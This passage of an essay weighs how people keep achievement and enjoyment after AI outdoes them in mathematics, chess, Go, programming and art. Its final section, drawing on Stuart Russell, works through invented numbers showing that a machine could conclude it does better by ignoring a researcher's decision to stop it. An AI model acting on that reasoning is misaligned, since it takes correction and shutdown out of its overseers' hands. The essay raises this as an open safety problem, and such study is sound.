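| Asks the question and thinks of the extra row and column | Checks the algebra | Nearly all |
| Asks the question and suggests comparing each square with the next | Thinks of the extra row and column and writes the proof | Some, for the question and the approach |
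| Counts the dots in the first twenty squares, as the machine tells her to | Does everything else | Almost none |

In the top row, she supplies the most valuable part, which the proof depends on and which may have taken her months. In the middle row, her work is still valuable, but she didn't have the idea that makes the proof work. In the bottom row, her counting is worth very little because the proof already covers every square. It takes her a dull afternoon, and being an excellent mathematician doesn't help.

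She can understand the finished proof equally well in all three cases. The person who does the counting may earn no credit and still see exactly why the totals are squares. Credit doesn't depend on being needed, either. The mathematician in the top row deserves credit for the idea because she had it, even if the machine could have found the proof alone in a minute.

In *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to Danaher and Nyholm, Tigard accepts that automation threatens achievement but argues that the idea of a "gap" rests on ambiguities. Scripter goes further, objecting that although Danaher and Nyholm may well be right that some achievements will disappear, they haven't shown that there will be fewer overall.

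Scripter gives two reasons for doubt. The first is what he calls achievement spread. If AI helps a doctor in rural West Virginia diagnose cancer as well as a specialist in Boston, specialists lose some of their distinction, but far more doctors can save lives. The second is achievement swap, in which a machine takes over one task and leaves a person more time for another. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had freed economists from difficult and tedious calculation, and that they now spend the time on difficult work they enjoy.

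Scripter considers a healer who cures everyone with a touch of her finger. Her cures would hardly be achievements, and neither would a doctor's if technology made medicine that easy. He replies that a doctor's other tasks will stay hard in the near and middle term, but this reply gets weaker as machines improve. Achievement is also harder to share in research than in medicine, because doctors with the same software can each treat their own patients, but only one mathematician can be the first to settle a conjecture.

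Scripter thinks workers who take orders from software have lost autonomy rather than achievement. The mathematician who counts dots seems to have lost both, since she used to choose her own problems.

### What AI systems have proved

Mathematics offers the best evidence of how this works in practice. In 2025 AI's mathematical abilities still seemed limited. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* described a Meta system that could solve some examples of a century-old type of problem about whether moving systems stay stable. It solved about 10% of randomly generated examples, compared with 2% for earlier programs, and needed a lot of human help. In the same article, Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and 2006 Fields Medalist, predicted that within a few years AI would suddenly solve thousands of conjectures.

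In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented attempts at ten research problems set by experts, with a warning that such proofs are hard to judge without expert review. In May, OpenAI published a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026), human researchers adapted the disproof's method a week later to disprove another major conjecture.

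OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed with results on ten more long-standing problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

The next announcement was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they do. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once for about 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and used millions of dollars' worth of computing.

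On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the number of primes stays as close as possible to a formula that estimates it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that many published results assume the hypothesis is true, so a correct proof makes them secure even if nobody understands the proof.

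Alpöge's proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result both come with versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. A person still has to confirm that the checked statement is the one mathematicians care about.

| Result in 2026 | What others have checked |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for a fluid with a force acting on it | Mathematicians who spoke to NPR thought it correct, but a preprint argued that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper |
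| The 719 manuscripts still in OpenAI's October collection | By OpenAI's count, 300 of the main results have Lean proofs |
| Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis | The organisations that look after Lean and its library of mathematics certified it the next day |
| Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster's Navier–Stokes proof, for a fluid with no outside force | Nobody outside the team had reported checking it by late November |

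OpenAI's October collection originally contained 722 manuscripts. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that a wrong sign in one of them also spoiled two others, and that OpenAI withdrew all three a day after releasing them. The Riemann proof has had the most thorough checks. Several independent programs confirmed it, and mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks at the University of Waterloo, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

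Alpöge's case resembles the middle row of the proof about odd numbers. He chose the approach, and Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied several key steps. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he admitted that his own summary of those steps "might make zero sense". He achieved a lot by Danaher and Nyholm's standards, because the result is extremely valuable, his choice of approach mattered, and he spent about six weeks on it. By Bradford's standard of competence, he can hardly claim credit for the parts he doesn't understand.

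It isn't clear that Claude can claim them either. Karlan doubts that AlphaGo achieved anything by playing Go, since it didn't find the game difficult and probably had no beliefs about what it was doing. If the same is true of Claude, part of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be nobody's achievement. By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the million dollars it offers for a proof. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the institute's president told the BBC the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

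### What mathematicians want from a proof

Many mathematicians say they have gained surprisingly little from these AI results. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, says OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript "is not written for humans", though he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was "super excited" about the Riemann proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

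In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain the disappointment by distinguishing two meanings of "proof". A logical proof is a chain of steps that a computer can check, which makes the result certain. An intelligible proof lets people grasp why the result is true and use the ideas elsewhere. In the proof about odd numbers, anyone can check the equation by multiplying out the brackets, but the picture of the extra row and column shows why it holds. The two kinds used to go together because no human could construct a very complicated logical proof without first understanding the main ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. They therefore say that OpenAI has given mathematicians an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but perhaps not yet a solution.

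They expect future AI to produce well-written proofs, but argue that mathematics would still not be "solved" because proving theorems is only one of its aims. Mathematicians also develop theories, ask new questions, train students and make beautiful things. Nobody wins at mathematics as people win at chess, so they think it more natural to treat AI as an assistant than as a competitor. They quote Jeremy Avigad, who says that drivers don't compete with their cars to see who can go faster.

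This is a good reply to anyone who thinks mathematicians have nothing left to want. It is less reassuring to a mathematician who wanted to develop theories and ask questions herself, because a machine might also become better than her at both.

Akshay Venkatesh, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, has written that mechanising thought will change "our understanding of what mathematics is". Lederman takes him to be suggesting that the subject might come to be about human understanding, and perhaps its artistry, rather than getting answers. The value of understanding something doesn't depend on how one compares with others, so people could still gain it after a machine had.

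Tao is more worried. He told AFP in September that he was "completely overwhelmed with an existential crisis in my field", according to The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026). In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, he compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the landscape but aren't where they want to go. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach mathematicians more than the final solution, so if a machine solves a problem too soon, they may miss what they would have learned by working on it.

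The Navier–Stokes case partly supports him. Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge had worked with help from AI for nearly a year on closely related problems when OpenAI heard rumours of a breakthrough and set its agents to work. Tao warned that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour can prompt such an effort (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their proof for a fluid with no outside force about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Mathematicians who are beaten to a result usually have related questions left to work on, as Scott did not after losing the race to the South Pole. The unit distance result also shows that a machine's proof can give people ideas as well as interrupt their work.

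Some of the anger is about the companies. In September, Maynard and 24 other Fields medallists signed a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. He told NPR that the episode could have been a wonderful example of collaboration, but human decisions had turned it into a messy battle. A human team with enough money and the same rumour could have behaved just as badly, so part of the harm came from the race rather than the machine's superiority.

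Money also affects who can still make discoveries. Karlan thinks AI will harm achievement most in unequal societies, where people who are already well off can use it to get further ahead. Vaishnavi Sundararajan at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi asked whether ordinary academics would ever have systems like those that cost OpenAI millions of dollars to run.

Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London is more cheerful. He spent a day using AI for routine work that would once have taken him weeks, and compared himself to a conductor who no longer has to play every instrument. He likes this swap of one kind of achievement for another. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, predicted in 2000 that computers might bring mathematics a golden age by doing the boring parts, but that it probably wouldn't last. An AI system has now twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he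 had spent considerable time on, which he found "very strange and not particularly pleasant".

In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, the economist Filipe Campante argues that people who can explain an AI's proof should be in greater demand, because knowledge is of little use if nobody understands it. He draws on an experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Readers who tried to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones then reported less trust in many news outlets, including that newspaper. But they visited its website more often and were more likely to keep their subscriptions, because a fairly reliable source had become more valuable to them.

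Campante is probably right for now, since there are 17 million lines of Riemann proof to explain. But his argument depends on good explanations being scarce. If machines learn to explain their proofs better than mathematicians can, people will still want to understand the proofs but won't need a mathematician's help.

Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford doubts that AI has yet shown the creative leaps that produce new mathematics. If he is right, mathematicians can still hope to be first with the most original ideas, though he thinks AI companies might target such ideas next.

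### Learning from a mind that knows more

A deeper fear is that people will eventually be unable to follow the machines' work at all. Douglas Hofstadter, the computer scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, worries that people would understand even a gentle superintelligence no better than cockroaches understand people. Lederman says he feels closest to Hofstadter, because he would lose his sense of taking part in a common effort if he could no longer follow the work.

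People already rely on discoveries they don't understand. A heart surgeon may know very little about the physics behind her scanner, but she knows that physicists understand it and could explain some of it to her. No human yet fully understands the Riemann proof, so a curious number theorist can ask only the machine.

Even so, the proof is weak evidence for Hofstadter's comparison, because much of the trouble is simply its length. If someone read one line every five seconds for eight hours a day, she would need

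17,000,000 × 5 ÷ 28,800 ≈ 2,950 days

or about eight years without a day off. Researchers are already trying to turn the code into explanations that specialists can follow, and a much shorter proof may exist. Cockroaches can't ask for a simpler version. For the comparison to hold, there would have to be important ideas that no person could grasp even with a patient teacher and plenty of time. Such ideas may exist, but a very long proof doesn't show that they do.

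Ted Chiang's very short story *Catching Crumbs from the Table* (2000) is set in a world much closer to the one Hofstadter feared. Beings far more intelligent than humans have taken over scientific research. Some human scientists have given up, while others now interpret what these beings publish and build. The interpreters don't expect to make an original discovery again, but they think their work is worth doing because it adds to what humans know.

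An essay in Nautilus discusses Chiang's idea favorably. Suppose aliens who knew all the answers landed on Earth. Scientists would first have to learn how to communicate with them. Learning what the aliens knew might take generations, and people would argue about what it meant. According to the essay, such lives would be "anything but boring". The essay adds that many early Western scientists believed God already knew the answers to their questions, and that this didn't discourage them but, if anything, gave them hope that there were rules to find.

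The comparison with God is incomplete because God didn't tell anyone how gravity keeps the planets in their orbits, so Newton could still be the first human to work it out. A scientist who learns the same thing from an alien or a machine loses that distinction. But she can still understand it, and on Bradford's theory coming to understand it may even be an achievement. A number theorist who spends five years working through the Riemann proof until she understands it will have done something difficult, and done it competently. That work could well be harder than proving anything she would have proved by herself.

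A better teacher would make the proof easier to understand. If the machine learns to explain it in one term of lectures, the number theorist will have less of an achievement to be proud of, but her students will understand something that nobody understood in 2026.

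## Enjoyment in chess, Go, programming and art after stronger machines

A number theorist who skips the machine's lectures and works through the Riemann proof alone makes the job harder than it has to be. Plenty of people do this sort of thing for pleasure, such as solving crosswords without looking at the answers or running where they could take a bus. If they enjoy the difficulty more than the result, a machine that reaches the result sooner needn't spoil their pleasure.

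### Unnecessary obstacles

The Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits built a theory of games on this idea. Lederman quotes his short definition, "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits breaks the definition into parts, which golf illustrates. A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole, a goal that anyone can understand without knowing golf. The rules limit her to certain means, hitting the ball with a club, and forbid better ones, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in. She accepts these rules because without them she would have no game to play.

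On this definition, every game has an easier way to reach its goal, because its obstacles are unnecessary. A chess player could trap the enemy king by moving pieces while her opponent is out of the room. A program that finds better moves than she can is another shortcut the rules can forbid, so it doesn't change the game. The same is true of what Lederman calls artificial projects, such as learning a piano piece, training for a marathon and skiing the last degree of latitude to the South Pole.

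The hospital researcher's obstacles, by contrast, are necessary as long as nobody knows an easier way to find out why the tumour resists the drug. If she keeps searching once a machine has published the answer, she is playing a game by Suits's definition, even though her days at the bench might look exactly the same. Whether she enjoys the work as much depends on whether she liked the difficulty for its own sake or because something depended on her overcoming it.

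In Iain M. Banks's novel *Look to Windward* (2000), the composer Ziller asks the machine mind that runs the artificial world where he lives whether it could write a symphony that nobody could tell from one of his. It says it could, and he asks why he or anyone else should then bother to compose. The mind tells him to think like a mountain climber. Some people struggle up a peak for days, in cold and danger, and find picnickers at the top who came by aircraft. Ziller says he would be extremely annoyed. The mind grants that the picnickers were a little rude, but says the climbers could have flown too if all they wanted was the view.

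This answer works well for climbers, who never needed to be on the mountain. But a composer usually wants more than the challenge of composing. He wants listeners to hear music they would not have heard without him, and a machine that can write the same music takes that away. The mind also replies that listeners would know and care that one of their own kind had written the piece. Experiments can test whether they would.

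A common objection to a life devoted to games is that they change nothing outside themselves. John Danaher, who wants to hurry the end of work, proposes a "utopia of games" in which everyone knows that the stakes are trivial. Some of his critics reply with a new version of the Sisyphus story, in which the stone rolls back a million times but stays at the top on the next attempt. Sisyphus now has a reachable goal and an enormous artificial obstacle, yet it is hard to believe that his life has become meaningful.

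The example of Sisyphus is less damaging than it looks, because he didn't choose his obstacle and so isn't playing a game by Suits's definition. His task is also very dull, and he soon has nothing left to learn from it. If he had volunteered, and the climb had taken skill, he would be much like an ultramarathon runner, and on Bradford's theory he would have achieved something. But the objection still applies to anyone who wanted to make a difference to other people. A doctor who went into medicine to relieve suffering won't find a substitute in chess, however well she plays. Suits himself saw a difficulty here, and his book ends with a utopia where only games remain and whose people decide that a life of nothing but games isn't worth living.

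Jason Polak, who commented on Lederman's essay, thinks most people can't find real meaning without objectives that go beyond games. Lederman answered that he climbs rocks, not very well, and that climbing is part of who he is. But Lederman also has a job, so Hyman Rosen, another commenter, is a closer test of the idea. Rosen had been retired for more than four years and spent his time on films, video games, books and social media. He said he was happy and did not look for meaning in his life. This is only one case, but it suggests that people can enjoy life even when its meaning is in doubt.

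### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess players have lived with stronger machines the longest. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the best programs have been stronger than any human for many years. According to Nautilus, more people now play chess than ever before. Chess.com has passed 150 million members, and more people also play in over-the-board tournaments.

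The growth in chess's popularity should not be credited to stronger machines. The biggest surge came in 2020, more than twenty years after Kasparov's defeat, when the pandemic kept people at home and millions of them watched *The Queen's Gambit*, a television drama about a chess prodigy. The internet also let people find an opponent at any hour. Website membership figures also include the accounts of people who soon stopped playing.

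The figures do support the more modest conclusion that an activity can remain enjoyable after a machine does it better, since chess hasn't shrunk. Strong programs, which players call engines, have also added some pleasures. An amateur can find out within seconds where she went wrong, which once took a patient and expensive teacher. Spectators who can't follow a grandmaster's plan can look at the engine's estimate of who is winning.

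Engines have changed how top chess players prepare more than how they play. Grandmasters used to analyse openings with a few trusted helpers and save their discoveries for an important match. Now they check every idea with an engine and memorise the best lines, sometimes for twenty moves or more. Their opponents have much the same engines, so both players may spend the first hour playing moves they have memorised. When Magnus Carlsen defended his world title against Fabiano Caruana in 2018, they drew all twelve games at the normal speed, though they were also very evenly matched.

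Polak thinks computers have made the world championship less interesting by turning so much of the game into technical practice, and that this is why people have taken up Fischer Random chess. The pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements, chosen at random before the game, so memorised openings are no use. Carlsen has promoted this version under the name Freestyle. In 2022 he said he would not defend his title again because he lacked the motivation, but after winning five title matches, he might have lost it even without computers. Bobby Fischer announced the new version in 1996, a year before Kasparov lost, because memorised openings already bored him.

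Suits's theory explains why chess players had this remedy. They choose their obstacles, so if a machine makes the old ones tedious, they can choose others. The cancer researcher can't do the same, because the obstacles come from the disease.

The theory also relies on everyone accepting the rules. A club player can see that her opponent has no engine, but an online player can't see what a stranger has open in another window. A superior machine can therefore harm a game without competing in it, by making players suspect each other.

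### Lee Sedol and professional Go

Lee Sedol's retirement from Go is harder to explain given chess players' resilience. He retired at only 36, partly because, he said, even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He later said that losing to AI had felt like the collapse of his entire world and that he could no longer enjoy the game.

On Suits's account, Lee Sedol had lost nothing he needed to play Go. His human opponents were as hard to beat as before, and AlphaGo was not going to enter their tournaments. Kasparov kept playing in the same situation until 2005. But a great player may be trying both to beat his opponent and to discover how good a move can be. If Lee cared about the second aim, part of his Go was closer to research than to a game, and AlphaGo did take that part from him. Lederman sympathizes with Lee and expects that he would react the same way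 to an automated champion of philosophy. He also suspects that he and Lee both have outdated values that a later culture will rightly revise.

Other professionals kept playing and got better. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare the player's estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the moves the program would have chosen. The quality of moves improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were more often good.

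Some of this is probably imitation. The first time a player tries a move learned from a program, it is new to the human record, and a program will naturally rate it highly. Even so, the results count against the fear that people stop trying once they can't be the best. They don't show whether the players enjoyed themselves more. Professionals now train with programs such as KataGo, and fans of Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean who has long led the world rankings, nicknamed him "Shintelligence" because his moves so often match a program's. A player who learned Go as a way to express himself might not welcome that comparison.

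### Challenge, skill and boredom

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi coined the term "flow" for being so absorbed in an activity that one forgets the time. People tend to enter it when they have a clear goal, can see how they are doing, and face a challenge that roughly matches their skill. A task that is much too hard makes them anxious, and one that is much too easy bores them.

Chess makes it possible to put rough numbers on the match. Players have ratings, and a standard formula predicts how many points a player will score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

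expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

The gap is the opponent's rating minus her own. For a club player rated 1,500, the formula gives these results.

| Opponent's rating | Her expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 1,100 | 0.91 |
| 1,500 | 0.50 |
| 1,600 | 0.36 |
| 3,500 | 0.00001 |

The bottom row roughly matches the ratings of the best engines, though those ratings come mainly from games between engines and so compare only loosely with people's. She could play such an engine 100,000 times and expect to score one point in total. Nobody would find flow in those games, but she doesn't have to play them. A website can find her an opponent rated 1,600 in a few seconds, or give her an engine weakened to that level.

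A stronger mind can disturb flow by taking over the challenging part of a task, but not just by existing. Most employers encourage people to hand over that part, whereas the rules of chess prevent it.

Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, reports on four experiments by Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and three colleagues. About 3,500 people did ordinary office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review of a subordinate. Some used ChatGPT for their first task and then did a different one unaided, while others did both unaided. The researchers measured how people felt and how well they performed.

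The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, a reprint of the team's own article for managers, reports that people using AI wrote warmer emails and performance reviews that were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when they moved on to a task without AI, their intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in the task for its own sake, fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. Both measures stayed about the same for people who had worked without AI throughout.

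With invented starting points, that would lower someone's motivation from 5.0 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale and raise her boredom from 3.0 to 3.6 on a similar scale. She would notice the difference but wouldn't be in despair.

The researchers think that AI removes the most demanding parts of a task, which are often what make it stimulating. Participants also felt less in control while working with AI. Their sense of control returned when they went back to working alone, but their enjoyment didn't, which is hard to explain if people only need their autonomy back. Perhaps the unaided task felt slow by comparison, and the feeling would pass. An effect seen on one task in one session can't show whether it would.

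Other research is mixed. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that giving people a passive role early in a creative task can make them less satisfied and their work worse, and may harm stronger writers more. If so, the people who lose the most pleasure are those who were good enough to enjoy the hard part. But *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which AI raised students' motivation. The professionals at Procter & Gamble also felt more enthusiastic with AI than without it.

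These findings can be reconciled because the studies differ in how hard the task was for the person and whether the AI was still there. A tutor that helps a stuck student brings the challenge closer to her skill, but the same tool leaves a manager who can already write a good review with too little to do. The Procter & Gamble study also asked people about working with AI, while the largest effects in Wu's experiments came after the AI was taken away. Chess players regularly switch between using an engine and playing without one, and they seem to enjoy both. They may avoid these effects because the engine helps them prepare for the part they love, which they then do without it.

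### Programmers and the puzzle

Computer programmers had no rule excluding machines from their work. By early 2026, AI systems could work on a programming task for minutes or hours and produce finished, tested software. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools and likes them, described a mood spreading among his colleagues that began as listlessness and could end in dread. He and the hosts of a podcast had named it "Deep Blue", with most of the credit going to one host, Adam Leventhal.

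Willison himself first felt this in 2023. He had spent years building tools to help journalists find stories in data, and expected the work to keep him happily busy for many more. Then he gave ChatGPT a file of several hundred thousand San Francisco police reports. With a couple of prompts, it did all the cleaning and analysis that he had planned to make possible over the next few years. He was thrilled for the journalists but wondered what purpose he still had.

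Willison had wanted both to help journalists and to enjoy building the software that helped them, and the two had always come together. Les Orchard, a programmer he quotes, thinks AI has separated these motives across the whole profession. Some programmers loved the craft of writing code and others loved getting something to work, but for years they did the same work and couldn't tell who belonged to which group. In his view, AI has divided them because it gives people who wanted working software a way to get it, while taking away the coding that the others loved.

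Paul Ford, who used to run a software firm, is mostly in the second group. He started finishing side projects that had sat in folders for a decade or more, spending perhaps half an hour a day on them. He rebuilt his personal website and realised that he would have paid someone else $25,000 to do it. An engineer at Apple is in the first group. He told the *New York Times* that writing code by hand can be fun and fulfilling, and that this is lost when the computer does it. Most of the more than 70 developers the newspaper spoke to were optimistic. But the Apple engineer asked for anonymity to avoid trouble with his employer, and Willison points out that others like him may have kept quiet.

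That is also a reason for caution about the AI company Anthropic's study of its own staff. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people in August 2025. One engineer had believed they loved writing code, but concluded instead that "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code". Others missed parts of it. Some worried that their deeper skills were fading, because it is hard to make time to learn when output comes so easily. These are self-reports given to an employer that sells the tool in question, and they don't show how many programmers elsewhere feel the same way. The mixed answers are still informative, because Anthropic had good reason to look for happy users and also found people who missed the old work.

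Willison remarked on the podcast that chess and Go players had already faced this and come out stronger. In *Deep Blue*, Susam Pal (2026) doubts that programmers can take the same comfort, because chess players still earn their reputations by beating other people, and nobody is very interested in watching them lose to a computer. People value a prototype's code because it is useful, and hardly anyone regards writing it as a sport or an art.

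In Suits's terms, chess fans pay to watch people overcome obstacles, while software customers pay to have obstacles removed. Jeremy Scheff, who wrote what he called an obituary for programming, remembers a job in which people paid him to solve tricky little logic puzzles, and paid him more for the trickier ones. People can still solve such puzzles by hand at home, but now they choose the obstacle themselves, nobody is waiting for the answer, and they have to earn a living at something else.

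Some puzzles don't last even as hobbies. Jake Boggan began working on Barnette's conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines, while studying in Budapest. He returned to it on and off for 24 years and really enjoyed the thousands of hours he spent on it. In October 2026 he saw a claimed proof in OpenAI's collection. He said it made him distantly sad, like hearing that a former girlfriend had died in a car crash.

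Boggan still enjoyed the hours he spent on the problem, and he can ignore OpenAI's proof and carry on. But few people enjoy returning to a crossword when the solution is in front of them. In chess, every game is a new problem, and knowing the best move in one game doesn't solve the next. Activities that keep supplying new obstacles therefore seem much safer from a superior mind than those with a single answer that someone can publish.

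AI gave some people pleasure that they later distrusted. Chad Whitacre, who had spent years looking for ways to pay free software developers, used a coding assistant on a side project for more than twelve hours a day for three days. He found it intoxicating, and his family found it strange. After a long weekend away from the computer, he found it strange too, as if he had let someone who belonged to a large company into his head. By the end of May 2026 he had left the technology industry. Those three days might have looked like flow from the outside. Absorption isn't always a sign that people would endorse how they are spending their time, which matters when judging AI tools by how enjoyable they are.

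Willison is more hopeful. In September he wrote that he and many others had come out of their crisis once they accepted that turning an exact specification into decent code was no longer a rare skill. He said there were many other problems to solve, and their experience helped with those. Ford wrote in the same month that the industry was slowly realising that really good software still needs people who think and work together. Both describe machines that are better than people at part of the job. If machines become better at the remaining parts too, the same programmers may again need to find their pleasure elsewhere, and less and less of the job may offer it.

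### Enjoying what others make

The examples so far concern the pleasure of doing something, but most people get at least as much pleasure from things they could never have made. Much of an audience's enjoyment comes from someone else's greater skill. People can enjoy Bach just as much without being able to write a fugue, and a reader who could write better novels than her favourite author would probably enjoy that author less.

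Lederman reads a lot of novels and knows he'll never write one. He thinks that if there were a superintelligence, no human would be among the great writers or sculptors of the day, but machines could supply much more than people ever have of almost any quality we now enjoy in art, whether solemn or silly. He thinks this art could help fill a life without work.

Some critics of Danaher's utopia of games argue that a person can gain meaning from understanding a scientific theory or taking in a great painting, even though somebody else did the discovering or the painting. Students seem to experience their studies this way, and not only as a route to a degree. Many philosophers would disagree, saying that a life spent receiving good things might be pleasant but that a meaningful life takes more. The critics think that the modern West overvalues striving, under the influence of Protestant ideas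 about work, and that Aristotle's praise of the contemplative life could correct the balance. They also point out that understanding is hardly ever passive, since it can take years to hear what is going on in a late Beethoven quartet.

One practical argument is that if nobody had to work and everyone took up writing novels, there would be far more novels than anyone wanted to read, and nearly all the authors would be disappointed by their lack of readers. Readers don't compete with one another in this way, because a million people can love the same book.

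They accept an uncomfortable consequence of their view, which is that people with little interest in science or art would find less meaning in a world without work than people with more. They suggest that teachers could awaken these interests, and that most people could do a few hours of paid care or teaching each week. This might help the young, but it would be little comfort to a 55-year-old man who loved driving lorries and has never cared for museums.

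The hospital researcher's situation is more promising. If she reads the machine's explanation and understands why the tumour resists the drug, she learns what she has wanted to know for 25 years. Whether she feels grateful or defeated probably depends on how recently she was still trying to find the answer herself.

### Whether it matters who made it

Polak raised a problem for the comparison between art and sport. Spectators at the high jump want to see a human being jump, so they don't mind that an aeroplane can go higher. But people who read a novel or listen to a song, he argued, are interested in the finished product and not in how it was made. If he is right, human artists will lose their audiences as soon as machines make better work.

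Tests in which people don't know the source tend to support him. The novelist Vauhini Vara had an AI model write passages for her unpublished novel, then sent four excerpts, two of them her own, to seven readers who knew her work very well. None of them identified more than half correctly, no better than chance. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) ran a much larger test in *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably*. Non-expert participants read poems by ten famous poets alongside AI imitations. They guessed the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and on average rated the AI's poems higher for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. Porter and Machery suggest that people liked the imitations because they were easier to understand, so the ratings aren't good evidence that the AI was the better poet.

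In *Bias Against AI Art Can Enhance Perceptions of Human Creativity* (2023), Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar describe six experiments with 2,965 participants. People valued art less when it was labelled as AI, even when they said they could not tell it from human work. They also thought more highly of a human artist's creativity when they compared the artist's work with work labelled as AI.

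So Polak describes people who don't know who made a work, while the machine mind in Banks's novel describes people who do. The mind would say that a blind test hides something the listener cares about, and in many cases that seems right. A woman who finds out that a machine wrote her husband's love letters has learned something important, even though the letters haven't changed. The label in these experiments might also have triggered prejudices that could fade. Some participants may have assumed that AI art is cheaply made or stolen, or marked it down because they thought they were supposed to.

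The history of watches suggests that a taste for human work can protect a few superb craftsmen when a better technology arrives. In 1969 the Japanese company Seiko introduced the first quartz wristwatch, which was accurate to a few seconds a month, far better than any mechanical watch of the time. According to Nautilus, quartz devastated the Swiss industry in the 1970s, but the survivors flourished by making mechanical watches more and more intricate. Some contain a tourbillon, a rotating device from 1795 that was meant to stop gravity from disturbing a pocket watch. In a wristwatch it only shows how good the watchmaker is, and people pay a great deal for it. This demand didn't help the ordinary watchmakers whose customers had only wanted to know the time.

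None of these experiments used art far better than anything a human could make, because no such art existed. A listener who prefers human work gives up very little when the machine's work is about as good. She would give up more if a machine's symphony moved her as no other music had, and she might then choose it on most evenings, though not necessarily all. A father who owns a magnificent recording of a Mahler symphony still goes to hear his daughter's school orchestra, and no better recording would keep him at home. But he goes because she is his daughter, and an unknown composer can't rely on family ties to fill a hall with strangers.

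## Why a more capable mind may not be a beneficial one

Most of the machines described so far do what somebody wants, such as playing good chess, writing pleasing poems or finding out why a tumour resists a drug. People worry about what that leaves for them to do. But a machine could be far more capable than the hospital researcher and still work towards something that she and her patients would hate.

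In Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, traces this danger to the way his field defined intelligence. People are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives, and AI researchers applied the same definition to machines. Machines had no objectives of their own, so people supplied the objectives. Russell would rather have beneficial machines, meaning machines whose actions we can expect to achieve *our* objectives.

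A machine can be intelligent without being beneficial if people give it the wrong objective. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then couldn't eat. Social media companies designed fairly simple algorithms to get more clicks. Russell thinks these algorithms pushed the political views of hundreds of millions of people towards extremes; less capable algorithms would have influenced fewer people.

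In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that nobody can specify human objectives completely and correctly for a machine that acts in the real world. He proposes machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences but start out unsure what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people say and do. This uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researcher's machine is about to start an experiment. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the result would be worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, it can expect to achieve

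0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it lets her decide, and she stops it only when the result would be bad, it can expect

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine does better by her standards if it defers to her. But people make mistakes. If she decides wrongly 40% of the time, deferring is worth only 2, and if she is wrong more often than that, the machine does better by ignoring her. A machine that knows much more than she does about tumours might conclude that she is wrong that often. Russell counts human irrationality among the unsolved problems. A machine that assumes people always act on their preferences will infer that someone who loses at chess wanted to lose.

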